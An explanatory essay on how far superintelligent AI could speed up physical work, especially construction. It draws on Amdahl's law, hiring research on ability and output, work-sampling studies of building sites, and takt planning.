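# How far greater intelligence speeds up physical work and organisational change

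## The question and the terms it needs

Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, which is work a person can do entirely through a computer. Physical work, such as construction, farming and freight, needs a body or a machine where the work happens. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much abundant superintelligence could speed up physical work, and about how much of the gain would have to wait for new machines, reorganised firms and changed rules.

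Suppose something far more intelligent replaced every planner, engineer and foreman in the building trade, while the labourers, machines, materials and regulations stayed the same. How much sooner would a house be finished, and how many more houses would the trade finish in a year? People who argue about "speed" often mix up these two questions, and the answers can be very different.

In this dispute, intelligence is the ability to find good plans, designs and decisions from given information. It does not include the means of carrying them out, such as robots, cranes or the authority to close a road. If it did, more intelligence would speed up building by definition.

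By 2026 an AI model had disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, a mathematical problem open for 87 years, but people still drove to work and long-distance trucking employed slightly more people than a decade earlier, as the economist Noah Smith noted on his blog Noahpinion. This contrast is limited evidence of how far AI can speed up physical work, because systems that capable are very new and trucking employment reflects only what firms have adopted so far, which may be well short of what they could adopt.

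Forecasts for the next stage differ widely. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra expects a population of superhuman AI agents to develop near-light-speed spacecraft, or machines that build things molecule by molecule, a year or two after it starts inventing on its own. The research group Epoch AI quotes her in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) and says such forecasts assume that the main bottleneck is a shortage of extremely able workers. A bottleneck is the input or step that limits the whole when the others improve. Epoch AI doubts that anyone has checked this assumption. Among the sceptics, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording objects in *Intelligence saturation* that nobody can construct a building with cleverness alone. That is true, but it leaves open how much more the labourers and machines already in construction would produce under better direction.

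### Better thinking, faster thinking, more copies

"More intelligence" can mean several things. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, compares these to a baker, who can improve by baking better cakes, baking a cake faster, or baking more cakes.

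In a building firm, better thinking might produce a frame with half as many joints, or a schedule in which the electricians never wait for the plasterers. Faster thinking would produce the same drawings as an ordinary engineer, but in an hour instead of a month. More copies would provide a competent engineer for every site, including sites too small to afford one today.

AI would probably bring all of this at once, but the effects differ. Copies help only where the work divides into parts. In the reading-group guide's example, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner. Minds are also much easier to copy than bodies. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* points out that developers could run millions of copies of a powerful AI as soon as they had trained it, whereas factories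 would need years to make millions of humanoid robots, even after someone had perfected one. Smith counts copying as the most obvious advantage of machine minds, and one that would remain even if intelligence itself runs into diminishing returns, as some researchers suspect.

### How soon and how many

Elapsed time is how long one project takes from start to finish. The output rate is how much the trade produces per year across all its projects, many of which run at the same time.

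An example with invented numbers shows that the time needed to finish one house can change without changing how many are finished per year, and vice versa. Suppose a house takes 200 days. People spend the first 40 on thinking work, such as drawing, calculating, ordering and deciding, and a crew spends the other 160 building. If the thinking became instantaneous, the house would be finished after 160 days and the owner would move in 40 days sooner. But if the designers were already drawing each house while the crew built the previous one, the crew never had to wait for a design. It would still finish one house every 160 days, so the town would get no more houses than before. Hiring a second crew instead would double the number of houses built per year, but each would still take 200 days.

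Both quantities improve only when better thinking shortens the crew's work. If a better design and sequence cut that work from 160 days to 100 (also an invented figure), and the thinking is still instantaneous, the house is finished in half the original time and each crew builds 1.6 times as many houses a year.

Speed and output per worker can also move in opposite directions. In *Rapid Construction Techniques*, the engineering commentator Austin Vernon describes a competition in which workers built a standard timber-frame house in less than three hours, to code and with no off-site prefabrication. The usual time is six to twelve months. A team of professionals from every trade spent months working on the design and construction strategy, and on the day many workers stood and watched until their few minutes of work came up. An industry that built every house this way would finish each one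 much faster but get less out of each worker. A superintelligent planner could do the months of planning at little cost, but the builder would still need the large crew, and Vernon remarks that it is hard to hire fifty plumbers at once.

### Amdahl's law

A formula from computing gives the gain in elapsed time. The computer architect Gene Amdahl presented the argument behind it in 1967 for programs running on several processors, but the formula holds for any job whose steps follow one another.

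Let the whole job take a time T, and let p be the share of that time which some improvement makes k times faster. The improved part used to take pT and now takes pT/k. The rest still takes (1 − p)T. The new total is (1 − p)T + pT/k, and dividing the old time by the new one gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

As k grows without limit, the term p/k vanishes and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p), which it can never exceed.

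In the invented house example, thinking takes 40 of the 200 days, so p is 0.2. Thinking ten times as fast cuts the job to 164 days. A hundred times as fast gives 160.4 days, and infinitely fast thinking gives 160, a speed-up of 200/160, or 1.25. Nearly all of the gain comes from the first factor of ten. The overall speed-up depends far more on p than on k. Speeding up 10% of a job ten-thousandfold makes the whole job only 1.11 times faster, while speeding up 99% of it a hundredfold makes the whole job about 50 times faster.

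This arithmetic is correct for faster thinking, but it doesn't limit what better thinking can do. The formula treats the other 160 days as fixed, while a better plan can shorten some of the steps that fill them and remove others. The three-hour house, for example, took more thought than an ordinary house, and the time on site fell from months to hours, though with many more workers.

So a value of p from today's timesheets may be badly misleading. *AI's most important number has never been measured* argues that, for office work, every published estimate of the share that has to stay human comes from studies of how people spend their time now, not from measurements of the minimum the work requires. The same measurement is missing for building. To forecast with Amdahl's law, we would need to know which of the 160 days are unavoidable, because concrete has to harden, and which come from habit,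 a shortage of crews, or delivery mistakes.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the head of an AI company, proposes in his influential essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that people treat intelligence as economists treat land, labour and capital, and ask about its marginal returns, or how much extra output comes from adding more of it while everything else stays fixed. He gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes, which gains little by hiring more pilots. Planes and pilots are complements, inputs that need each other, so adding more of one helps less and less while the other stays fixed. Amodei asks which inputs will limit output in this way once intelligence is plentiful.

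The AI he has in mind is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed, and runs as millions of copies, so it combines all of Bostrom's kinds of superintelligence. It has no body, but it can use a computer to direct people, order materials and control machines. In the invented example of the 200-day house, the speed alone would cut the work to between 160.4 and 164 days. Any further saving has to come from the quality of the thinking or the number of thinkers.

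Amodei rejects two extreme views of what greater intelligence would do. The first is that superior intelligence would build on itself and transform the world within seconds or days. He answers that building hardware and running biological experiments take time, even for a "country of geniuses". The second is that real-world data and social factors already limit the pace of progress, so intelligence beyond the human level would add very little. He finds this equally implausible because he can think of hundreds of scientific and even social problems on which a large group of very smart people would make much faster progress, especially if they could act in the world as well as analyse it. He credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matthew Yglesias with raising the second view seriously, though he doubts that either fully believes it.

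Between the extremes, Amodei lists five things that limit intelligence or complement it. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells grow at a fixed rate, people take time to answer, and experiments often have to follow one another, so a large project may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can shorten. The second is missing data, as in particle physics, which has many ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Third, some systems are inherently complex or chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can today. Fourth, humans impose constraints through law, habit and government. He gives nuclear power, supersonic flight and elevators as examples of technologies held back by regulation or misplaced fear. The fifth is physical law. On a building site, the corresponding limits are the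 time concrete takes to harden, the lack of data on ground that nobody has drilled yet, the unpredictability of the weather, the need for a permit and the strength of steel.

He calls only one of the five factors, physical laws, absolute. The others limit progress heavily at first and less over time, because people and AIs can apply intelligence to the limits themselves. They can find a laboratory method that replaces slow experiments on live animals, build a bigger accelerator that yields the missing data, or improve the system of clinical trials. Intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors", though they never disappear entirely. He says the key question is how fast this happens and in what order, and he tries to answer it for biology, neuroscience, economic development, governance and work. He mentions robotics, manufacturing and energy but sets them aside. The essay therefore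 offers a way to ask the question about construction, but no estimate.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) calculates marginal returns to intelligence in a neighbouring field, scientific research. His simplest illustration has two equally weighted inputs that both start at 1. If they combine as in Amdahl's law and one grows without limit, the result rises from 1 towards a limit of 2. His full model assumes fairly strong complementarity and that a third of research spending goes to machines and other non-labour inputs. Making all of those inputs infinitely productive multiplies the rate of progress by 2.25. Amdahl's formula with p at one third would give 1.5. Jones's figure is higher by a further factor of 1.5 because the laboratory can move the money it saves to the tasks that people still do. If AI improves only half of the non-labour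 inputs, the rate of progress is multiplied by 1.44.

In this model, a tenfold gain would require AI to take over roughly half of the tasks that human researchers do now, however well it did them. The figures depend on the assumed complementarity and describe laboratories, so they can't be assumed to hold for building sites. But it is probably true there too that once thinking is no longer the slow part, progress depends more on how many of the remaining steps intelligence can speed up than on how much better it gets at the steps it already speeds up.

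### If intelligence goes far beyond the best humans

A commenter on a copy of Amodei's essay on the web forum LessWrong objected that Amodei appears to assume that, for five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, there will be something like a million AIs that are a bit smarter than the smartest humans and perhaps a hundred times faster. The commenter asked why progress should stop there instead of continuing to AIs that are radically smarter, faster and more numerous. They wanted to see a curve of energy or industrial production with everyone going as fast as possible, and expected energy production to grow by a factor of more than ten billion by 2035 if AIs beat the top human experts in 2027.

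Amodei gives a partial answer in a footnote, where he says he thinks powerful AI will probably help to create still more powerful AI, but that this will change less than one might imagine because factors other than intelligence will eventually set the pace. A second commenter quoted the footnote as Amodei's likely answer but was not persuaded. The commenter asked how anyone could be confident, for most of the bottlenecks on the list, that there is no way to speed them up or get around them when AIs would be putting in many times more intellectual labour than civilisation has ever spent on any topic.

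That is a fair question, but it is weaker than it first appears. The lack of a proof that a limit is permanent is no evidence that a quick way around it exists, and the ten-billion-fold figure came without a derivation. The two sides disagree about how fixed such limits are. If the 160 building days were truly fixed, a mind a thousand times better than the best engineer would finish the invented house no sooner than one that was merely very fast. If most of those days come from choices somebody could make differently, greater intelligence could eliminate many of them. In another footnote, Amodei says the pace he describes is probably close to what society can absorb without extreme turbulence, so part of his moderation may concern how fast people would want to go rather than how fast they could.

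Epoch AI suggests a method that doesn't require knowing what a superintelligence would be like. It is to estimate how long a billion AIs, each matching the top human experts, would need to build one definite piece of technology, given how fast they run and what machines they control. If they could build it within a few years, a billion much smarter AIs surely could too. The three-hour house sets a similar minimum, because human planners managed it and a superintelligence with the same workers and materials should do at least as well. But if AIs at the level of the best human experts would fail at a task, that doesn't show that smarter ones would fail too.

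## What more intelligence adds to a manual worker's output

The simplest way to add intelligence to a building site may be to have an AI guide the people who already work there. It might watch a roofer through a camera and tell him through an earpiece where to start, what to fetch next and which tile he has set crooked. His strength and tools would stay the same. Some evidence on how much this could add to his output comes from psychologists who study hiring. For about a century, they have measured how much better more intelligent workers perform than less intelligent ones in the same job.

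### How much workers in the same job differ

Every job has fast and slow workers, and the gap widens as the job gets more complicated. *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) puts the standard deviation of workers' output at about 19% of the average in simple jobs, 32% in jobs of medium complexity and 48% in complex ones. If output follows a bell curve, about one worker in six produces more than one standard deviation above the average. The percentages exclude sales jobs, where output varies considerably more.

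Hunter and colleagues corrected raw output figures for two distortions. A single week's count includes luck, which exaggerates the differences between workers. Employers have also turned away some of the weakest applicants, so the workers they hired differ less than all the applicants would.

Manual workers' output varies for many reasons. A fast bricklayer may have a stronger back, steadier hands, ten more years in the trade or more motivation. Only part of the spread comes from intelligence, so an AI that supplies only good thinking can add only that part.

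### How much of the difference goes with ability

Psychologists measure ability with tests of vocabulary, arithmetic reasoning and spatial reasoning. They call what these tests have in common general mental ability, and calculate its correlation with performance at work. The correlation is 0 if ability does not predict performance. At 0.5, people one standard deviation above the mean in ability perform, on average, half a standard deviation above the mean at work.

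The best-known figures come from *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998), which cites an analysis of more than 32,000 employees in 515 civilian jobs. The correlation between intelligence and job performance was 0.58 in professional and managerial jobs, 0.51 in jobs of medium complexity, 0.40 in semi-skilled jobs and 0.23 in completely unskilled jobs. Ability therefore matters less in simple jobs, where workers also differ less from one another.

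A formula that psychologists use to put a value on hiring tests combines the two facts:

extra output = r × SD × z

Here r is the correlation between ability and performance, SD is the standard deviation of output as a share of average output, and z is how many standard deviations the worker's ability is above average. For a worker with an IQ of 145, which about one person in 740 reaches, z is 3. The extra output is then 3 × 0.23 × 0.19, or about 13%, in unskilled work, and 3 × 0.58 × 0.48, or about 84%, in professional and managerial work. The 13% figure may be slightly off, because the 0.19 covers unskilled and semi-skilled jobs together while the 0.23 covers only unskilled jobs.

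If every labourer on a site became as clever as the cleverest person in a small town, they would do about an eighth more manual work.

Even this may overstate the gain from an AI that only gives advice, because people who score well on reasoning tests also tend to have somewhat better coordination. *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance* (Hunter and Hunter, 1984) separates the two. As jobs get simpler, the weight of mental ability in predicting performance falls from 0.58 to 0.07, while the weight of coordination and dexterity rises from zero to 0.46. Using 0.07 in the formula reduces the gain in the simplest jobs from 13% to about 4%. For drivers and other vehicle operators, whose weight for mental ability is 0.14, the gain is about 8% if driving counts as a simple job. For trades and crafts, a weight of 0.39 and the 32% spread of skilled work give a gain of about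 37%. An AI's advice would therefore probably raise an electrician's output much more than a labourer's.

### The dispute over the correlations

Since 2022 psychologists have argued about whether these correlations are far too high. That year Paul Sackett and colleagues reanalysed the older evidence and estimated a correlation of 0.31 for jobs in general, compared with Schmidt and Hunter's 0.51. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) then pooled only studies from this century, with 153 samples and 40,740 people, and found a correlation of 0.22.

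Much of the dispute is about the correction for range restriction. Height predicts little about who scores most among professional basketball players, because nearly all of them are tall. Similarly, ability may look unimportant among the people in a job if employers never hired anyone who lacked it. Earlier researchers assumed that ability varied only about two thirds as much among workers as among applicants, and raised the correlations accordingly. Later work on the same test put the ratio at nearly nine tenths, which calls for a much smaller correction.

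Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, defends the higher figures. He argues that employers who never give an intelligence test still select on intelligence through schooling and interviews, and that people drift towards jobs that suit their ability. He also points out that the 0.51 refers to jobs of medium complexity while the 0.31 mixes all kinds of jobs, so the two are not comparable. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) renewed the defence in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, and the dispute continues.

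How studies measure performance matters more for manual work. Most rely on supervisors' ratings, and a supervisor may value a quick-witted worker for reasons other than the number of bricks they lay. Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, used the technical reports on the test behind the older figures to separate ratings from production records. In jobs of medium complexity, ability correlated 0.46 with ratings and 0.39 with production. In simple jobs, the figures were 0.35 and 0.21. The production figures are the best fit here because the formula multiplies them by a spread in output.

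The table gives the extra output of a worker three standard deviations above average in ability, under each set of correlations.

| Job level | Standard deviation of output | With the correlations of Schmidt and Hunter | With the production records of Salgado and Moscoso | With 0.22 for every job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | 19% | 13% | 12% | 13% |
| Semi-skilled | 19% | 23% | 12% | 13% |
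| Skilled | 32% | 49% | 37% | 21% |
| Professional and managerial | 48% | 84% | no data | 32% |

The last column applies one average to all jobs, so it probably overstates the gain for the simplest work and understates it for the most complex. It also combines a lightly corrected correlation with a fully corrected spread, which may lower its estimates further. With a correlation of 0.31 instead of 0.22, the gains would be 18%, 30% and 45% at the three levels of spread. The dispute hardly matters for unskilled work, because every column gives 12% or 13%. For skilled trades, the gain is between a fifth and a half.

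Ability helps people far more in learning a job than in doing it. Salgado and Moscoso found that in simple jobs, ability had a correlation of 0.58 with instructors' ratings of trainees, nearly three times its correlation with later production. If an AI can give workers the advantage that quick learners have, it may help most in their first months. That would matter much more to a trade that had to take in many newcomers at once than to a crew that has worked together for years.

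### Why the line can't go on for ever

The formula assumes a straight-line relationship between ability and output, which nobody has measured at levels of ability far above the average. Its result for a superintelligence a hundred standard deviations above the average, which would make an unskilled labourer 437% more productive, is therefore meaningless. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2012), a study of curved relationships between personality traits and job performance, notes that both common hiring practice and the usual calculations of its value rest on the same straight-line assumption.

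The evidence barely reaches workers even three standard deviations above average, an IQ of 145. Hunter and Hunter cite a count of more than 1,500 hiring studies, which averaged 68 workers each. A random group of 68 people has about a one in eleven chance of including someone with an IQ that high. Psychologists also built the formula for the smaller differences that hiring produces. Employers usually hire 30% to 70% of applicants. On a bell curve, even if they used a perfect test, the average person hired would be only about 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations above the average applicant.

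Earnings also provide evidence about the top of the ability range, because tax records and military tests cover whole generations of men. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, followed 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a conscription test. Average ability rose with pay over most of the pay range, but levelled off above €60,000 a year at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly below the men who earned just less than they did.

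This may not mean that greater intelligence stops raising earnings beyond a certain point, because Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, found no such plateau in comparable Finnish records. In Finland, average ability rose faster near the top of the pay scale. The highest-earning 1% scored on average at the 80th percentile of ability, 12 percentiles above men at the 90th percentile of earnings. His paper is a very preliminary draft, and he could not explain why the two countries differ.

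The Swedish result also shows how clever the highest earners are, whereas the question here is how much more the cleverest people earn. If luck or family background decides who gets the best-paid jobs, ability could level off among top earners even while greater ability still raises people's pay. Terviö also looked at the data that way and found that average earnings kept rising with test scores, and rose more steeply at the highest scores. This is weak evidence about roofers, though, because pay is a loose measure of output and the best-paid jobs involve little physical work.

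Greater intelligence should bring diminishing gains in manual work because equipment limits how much a worker can do. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* observes that someone on an assembly line can't work faster than the line moves, and that a crane operator needs real skill but can't lift more than the crane allows. Once the operator wastes no movement, more intelligence won't increase the amount lifted.

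### A better method for the same worker

The formula could also underestimate what intelligence adds, because it leaves out changes of method. Hiring studies compare people who do the same job, mostly with the same tools and in the same way. If one labourer thinks of a better way to stack bricks and the others copy him, everyone's output rises and the difference between them disappears. A statistic based on differences between workers will therefore miss the gain, however large it is.

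In the early twentieth century, the American building contractor Frank Gilbreth studied how bricklayers moved and set about removing unnecessary motions. Much of the wasted effort was in stooping, so he designed a scaffold that kept the bricks at a convenient height. He also had lower-paid labourers sort and arrange the bricks beforehand so that the bricklayer didn't have to turn each one over to find its best face. By his account, these changes substantially raised output per bricklayer without the bricklayers becoming any more intelligent.

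Gilbreth's contemporary Frederick Taylor made a similar claim, that labourers loading pig iron at Bethlehem Steel moved far more of it once managers told them exactly when to lift and when to rest. Historians who compared Taylor's story with other records have cast doubt on important parts of it. Both men also made money by selling their methods, so their accounts are weaker evidence than a controlled trial. Gilbreth's is more persuasive because it is easy to see why picking up a brick at waist height takes less time than picking one up off the ground.

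Second Thoughts gives a simple model of how such gains multiply. If a weak programmer makes a plan with twice as many steps as necessary and takes twice as long over each step, the project takes four times as long. A worker's own ability mostly affects the time per step, while the method sets the number of steps. On a building site, the method can come from someone other than the worker. One clever person, or one AI, can find a plan with half the steps, and thousands of people who could never have found it can follow it.

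Better working methods are therefore the more promising way for superintelligence to raise output, because one discovery can help on every site without each worker having to be highly intelligent. Gilbreth's bricklayers had plenty of waste to remove, but a trade that has already had a century of scaffolds, mortar mixers and time studies may have less. Correlations between test scores and output can't show how much is left.

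### The tenfold estimate

Forethought makes the boldest estimate of what AI direction could do for human labour. It expects a first stage of industrial growth in which people still do the physical work while phones or other sensors record their movements. AI systems would give each worker real-time advice, improve processes across whole factories and adjust plans as hundreds of people carried them out. This could begin before good robots exist because it requires only better thinking, though regulation and people's willingness to adapt would affect the pace.

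Forethought's estimate, from what it calls a rough research note, multiplies three factors: better individual workers double output, better-run organisations triple it, and more people doing manual work double it again. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10.

The first factor rests partly on pay, since American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, and partly on studies in which the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Those studies fit well with hiring research, in which a worker three standard deviations above average in output, from whatever cause, produces 57% more than average in a simple job and 96% more in a skilled one. But to bring everyone to that level, an AI would have to supply everything the best workers have, including their dexterity, stamina and experience. In the table, ability alone multiplies output by about 1.1 in unskilled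 work and by 1.2 to 1.5 in skilled work. The rest of the doubling would have to come from better methods or harder work. Constant monitoring might well make people work harder, but that gain would come from supervision rather than intelligence, and the monitoring would probably be unpopular.

The first two factors also seem to overlap. Forethought takes the second factor from a comparison in which top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, but part of that difference may come from better workers and better machines. Suppose, for illustration, that better workers account for a factor of 1.5 out of the 3 and everything else for the remaining 2. Doubling every worker's output already includes the 1.5, so the two factors together give 2 × 2, or 4, instead of 6. If part of the remaining 2 comes from machines, which advice can't supply, the combined figure is lower still.

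The third factor assumes that AI takes over office work and that former office workers take manual jobs. Total output rises, but each manual worker produces no more than before, so the gain doesn't come from greater intelligence on the site. The newcomers would also need ladders, vans and cranes. If doubling the workforce with the same equipment raised output by half (another invented figure), the third factor would be 1.5, and the whole estimate would fall from 12 to 6.

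A sixfold rise in physical output with no new robots would still be extraordinary. Forethought also accepts that AI could raise workers above today's best human performance, and Gilbreth's scaffold is an example of how that might happen. But most of the estimated rise comes from how firms organise the work and how many people do it, and very little from individual workers having better judgement. Firms can change the instructions a worker hears through an earpiece faster than they can reorganise the work or change the number of people doing it.

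### Trials of AI guidance

Experiments could settle some of this more directly than correlations can. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices carried out hands-on tasks in a laboratory. AI help did not significantly improve the main outcome. This is evidence against the idea that a chatbot lets a novice immediately work like an expert. It is weak evidence about what the best guidance could do, because the participants used models from mid-2025 and a trial of that size could miss a modest benefit. It is also weak evidence about experienced tradespeople, who already know the movements and might gain more from better sequencing.

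A trial on building sites would have to be large if the gains from AI guidance are as small as the hiring research suggests. If workers' output has a standard deviation of 19%, an experimenter would need about 35 workers with AI guidance and 35 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a 13% gain at the usual level of significance. Detecting a 4% gain would take about 350 in each group. The trial would also have to count output for more than a week. Salgado and Moscoso report that, in jobs without piece rates, the reliability of output counts is 0.55 for one week, 0.83 for four weeks and 0.97 for thirty, where 1 would mean a count free of random error. By contrast, a doubling of output would be obvious within days on a handful of sites.

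## Where the time goes in a construction project

Even if AI guidance made every worker on a site faster, the owner might not move in any sooner. If the bricklayers finish a week early but the roof beams arrive on the same date as before, the roofers can't start any earlier. The time greater intelligence could save depends on which steps hold up the others, and on what people do while they wait.

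### The longest chain of steps

During design, architects and engineers draw the building and calculate its strength. An authority then checks the drawings and gives permission to build. Procurement means choosing suppliers and ordering parts, and some parts, such as lifts and electrical switchgear, can take months to make. On site, crews dig and pour the foundations, put up the frame, and add the walls and roof. During the fit-out, electricians, plumbers, plasterers and painters work through the rooms. Inspectors then check that the building is safe to use.

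Some steps have to follow one another, since nobody can put up a frame before the foundations exist, while others can overlap. A planner lists every step, its duration and the steps it has to wait for, and then works through the list from start to finish with two rules:

earliest start = latest finish among the steps it waits for

earliest finish = earliest start + duration

A project's critical path is the chain of steps that must follow one another and takes the longest to complete. It sets the earliest possible completion date. Steps outside it have slack, which means they can run late by some amount without delaying the project.

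Suppose the foundations and frame take 14 weeks, a lift takes 10 weeks to arrive, and the lift fitters need both before they can start. The lift then has four weeks of slack. Delivering it in one week doesn't shorten the project, because the fitters still have to wait for the frame. If a better plan cuts the foundations and frame to 8 weeks, the fitters can start only four weeks sooner, not six, because they now have to wait for the lift, which has become part of the critical path. Amdahl's formula doesn't capture this, because it assumes that the steps run one after another.

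### What people on site are doing

Work sampling is the usual way to find out how workers spend their time. An observer tours the site at random moments and notes what each person is doing. Direct work is the act of building, such as laying a brick or joining a pipe. Support work, such as reading drawings or fetching tools, makes direct work possible, and everything else counts as delay.

*What a Waste of Time* (Wandahl, Neve and Lerche, 2021) compiles 474 such measurements made since the 1970s. Direct work took 43.6% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 16.5 percentage points. Averages for single trades run from about 31% in civil engineering to 47% in electrical work, but the differences are not statistically significant. Much of the uncertainty comes from definitions, since some observers count carrying a pipe as support work and others count it as waste.

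A Finnish team collected more detailed data by putting cameras on workers' helmets. In *Unlocking Productivity*, Görsch, Seppänen and colleagues (2024) filmed 14 electricians, plumbers and ventilation installers on four building sites and classified 156 hours of their work, leaving out breaks.

| Activity | Share of working time |
|---|---|
| Installing (direct work) | 18.9% |
| Preparing the work and handling materials on the spot | 31.1% |
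| Discussion | 10.3% |
| Waiting and other activity unrelated to the work | 10.1% |
| Measuring, inspecting, cleaning and maintenance | 9.8% |
| Hauling materials | 9.5% |
| Moving about | 4.2% |
| Searching for things | 4.0% |
| Redoing faulty work | 2.0% |

The Finnish study's figure of 18.9% is far below the average of 43.6%, but it is based on a narrow definition of direct work. Including preparation and material handling raises it to 50%.

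The average activity lasted about a minute before the worker switched to something else. Nearly three quarters of the interruptions were harmless, lasting about a minute and a half on average while workers got the next piece ready. The longer interruptions took up 74% of the interrupted time. When workers lacked something they needed, it was most often materials (36% of cases), followed by equipment (20%) and another trade's unfinished work (also about 20%). Poor drawings and unclear instructions together made up only 5%. On these sites, getting materials to the right room on time would have prevented many of the interruptions, while a cleverer architect would have prevented few.

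Suppose ideal planning eliminated all the searching, moving about, rework and hauling over more than 30 metres, and half of the discussion and waiting. By these figures, the installers would need roughly a quarter less time for the same installation. This estimate is probably too high, because someone else would still have to carry the pipes. It is also based on 14 volunteers, filmed during the pandemic, in trades chosen for study because they seemed to waste a lot of time.

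Faulty work may be a smaller problem than builders often suppose. *How much does field rework in construction actually cost* (2026), a summary from the American Society of Civil Engineers, describes Peter Love's study of one contractor's records. Correcting faulty work before completion cost 0.38% of the contract value on average. The contractor's quality managers thought that repairs after completion cost about as much again, which would bring the total to 0.76%. Earlier estimates ran as high as 12.4%, but they included changes to the order as well as quality problems. If the low figure is typical, a superintelligence that prevented every mistake on site would save less than 1% of the cost. It might save a larger share of the time, since one leaking pipe can hold up several trades.

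Forecasting productivity from any of these shares is risky. Josephson and Björkman (2013) studied plumbers in Scandinavia for *Why do work sampling studies in construction?* and concluded that work sampling has little value for measuring productivity, because conditions vary so much between situations. They found the data useful for discussing improvements with workers and managers. Other researchers have found that output tends to rise with the share of direct work. But time shares, like hiring studies, miss the gains from better methods, because a bricklayer who stoops for every brick counts as doing direct work the whole time.

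Time shares also describe what workers do, while elapsed time depends on what happens to the building. Researchers who tracked workers with radio beacons in a Helsinki apartment renovation found that, for a typical task, someone was steadily at work in the apartment for only 21% to 65% of the working hours between the task's start and finish. When the tilers were away from an apartment, they might have been busy on another floor.

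### What better planning has recovered

Some industrial builders use a method called Advanced Work Packaging, in which designers, buyers and builders agree on the order of construction early. In the on-site part of the method, called WorkFace Planning, planners give a crew a job only when its drawings, materials, tools and access are all ready.

*Examining the impact of Advanced Work Packaging and WorkFace planning* (2025) compares large industrial projects with and without these methods, using work sampling from two companies. Across 61 projects measured by a productivity consultancy, direct work averaged 35% under traditional planning, 40.2% with the site-level method alone and 42.75% with the full method. Across 23 projects of an engineering firm, it averaged 46.4% under traditional planning and 52.9% with the site-level method. If people install at the same pace under each method, the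 full method would cut the hours needed by 18% in the first group, and the site-level method would cut them by 12% in the second.

Nobody assigned the methods to projects at random, so the companies that adopted them may already have been better run. Even if planning caused the whole difference, delays still took 34% of the time in the best-planned group at the consultancy and 27% at the engineering firm. A much better planner might recover much of that time, or most of it may have been lost to weather, broken machines and late lorries, which no plan prevents.

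Another kind of planning shortens the job without making anyone work faster or waste less time. In takt planning, the planner divides the building into zones and sends the trades through them like the wagons of a train, all moving on at the same beat. With n trades, m zones and a beat of length t, the total time is

T = (n + m − 1) × t

because the first trade needs m beats to pass through every zone, and the last trade finishes n − 1 beats after it.

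In a hypothetical building with ten floors and ten trades, the fit-out takes 19 weeks if each trade spends a week on each floor. If the planner divides each floor into five zones and each trade spends a day in each zone, it takes 59 working days, or just under 12 weeks. Every trade still does ten weeks of work. The seven weeks saved were time when rooms that one trade had finished stood empty until the next arrived. However small the zones, the fit-out can't take less than ten weeks unless the trades work faster.

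The beat, or takt time, can be very short. On one single-room job, planners cut it to one hour, and the work took three days instead of more than ten. *Achieving a 4-Hour Takt Time* (Riekki, Rannisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the conversion of an office building into a 352-room hotel, in which each trade had half a working day per room. About fifteen experienced staff spent two days breaking the work into steps, and two people later refined the plan full-time for about three months. Once work began, the trades met every day for 30 to 45 minutes, and over 16 months they recorded more than 7,000 problems, or about twenty per working day. The managers and the client considered the schedule a success, although there was no similar hotel to compare it with. The fast phase covered only the rooms and corridors, and the whole project, including demolition and structural work, took about two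 and a half years.

Giving each trade a short time slot leaves little room for error, because a trade that loses a day holds up every trade behind it. Munkvold, Lædre and Drevland (2026), in *Implementation of Daily Takt in Construction*, studied a Norwegian housing project where each trade had one day in each pair of apartments instead of the usual week. They interviewed ten of the people who ran it. The difficulties included wrong estimates of the workload, poor planning, trouble with digital tools, cramped space and subcontractors who didn't have enough people. Better thinking could fix the estimates and the plan, and could predict when a subcontractor would be short of workers, but it couldn't supply the missing workers.

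Human planners achieved these gains, and a capable AI with the same information could probably do at least as well. Independent measurements of AI planners on real sites are still scarce, and a software company's figures for its own product are a poor substitute. The biggest change might be on small sites, because someone building a single house can't pay two people to refine a schedule for three months.

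AI could also greatly reduce the labour needed to know what is happening on site. Görsch and colleagues collected 408 hours of video but had the resources to classify only 176 of them, because people had to watch the footage themselves. Software that recognised the same activities could classify video from every site every day. Workers might not accept this, however. Many of those the Finnish researchers approached were sceptical, and the researchers muted the sound and blurred faces to meet the concerns of the unions and an ethics committee.

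### How fast a building can physically go up

Some waits come from the materials rather than from how the work is organised. Concrete hardens through a chemical reaction between cement and water, and engineers usually specify the strength it must reach after 28 days. Crews rarely wait that long, since a new floor can often carry some load within days. Drying can take longer. A common rule of thumb allows one day per millimetre for a cement floor layer up to 50 millimetres thick, so a 50-millimetre layer needs about seven weeks before anyone can glue flooring to it.

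Cranes also limit how fast a building goes up. If a crane makes one lift every six minutes for ten hours a day, it makes 100 lifts a day, and a building that needs 6,000 lifts takes 60 days of crane work (all figures are invented). Running the crane day and night would cut this to 25 days, plus any time lost to wind.

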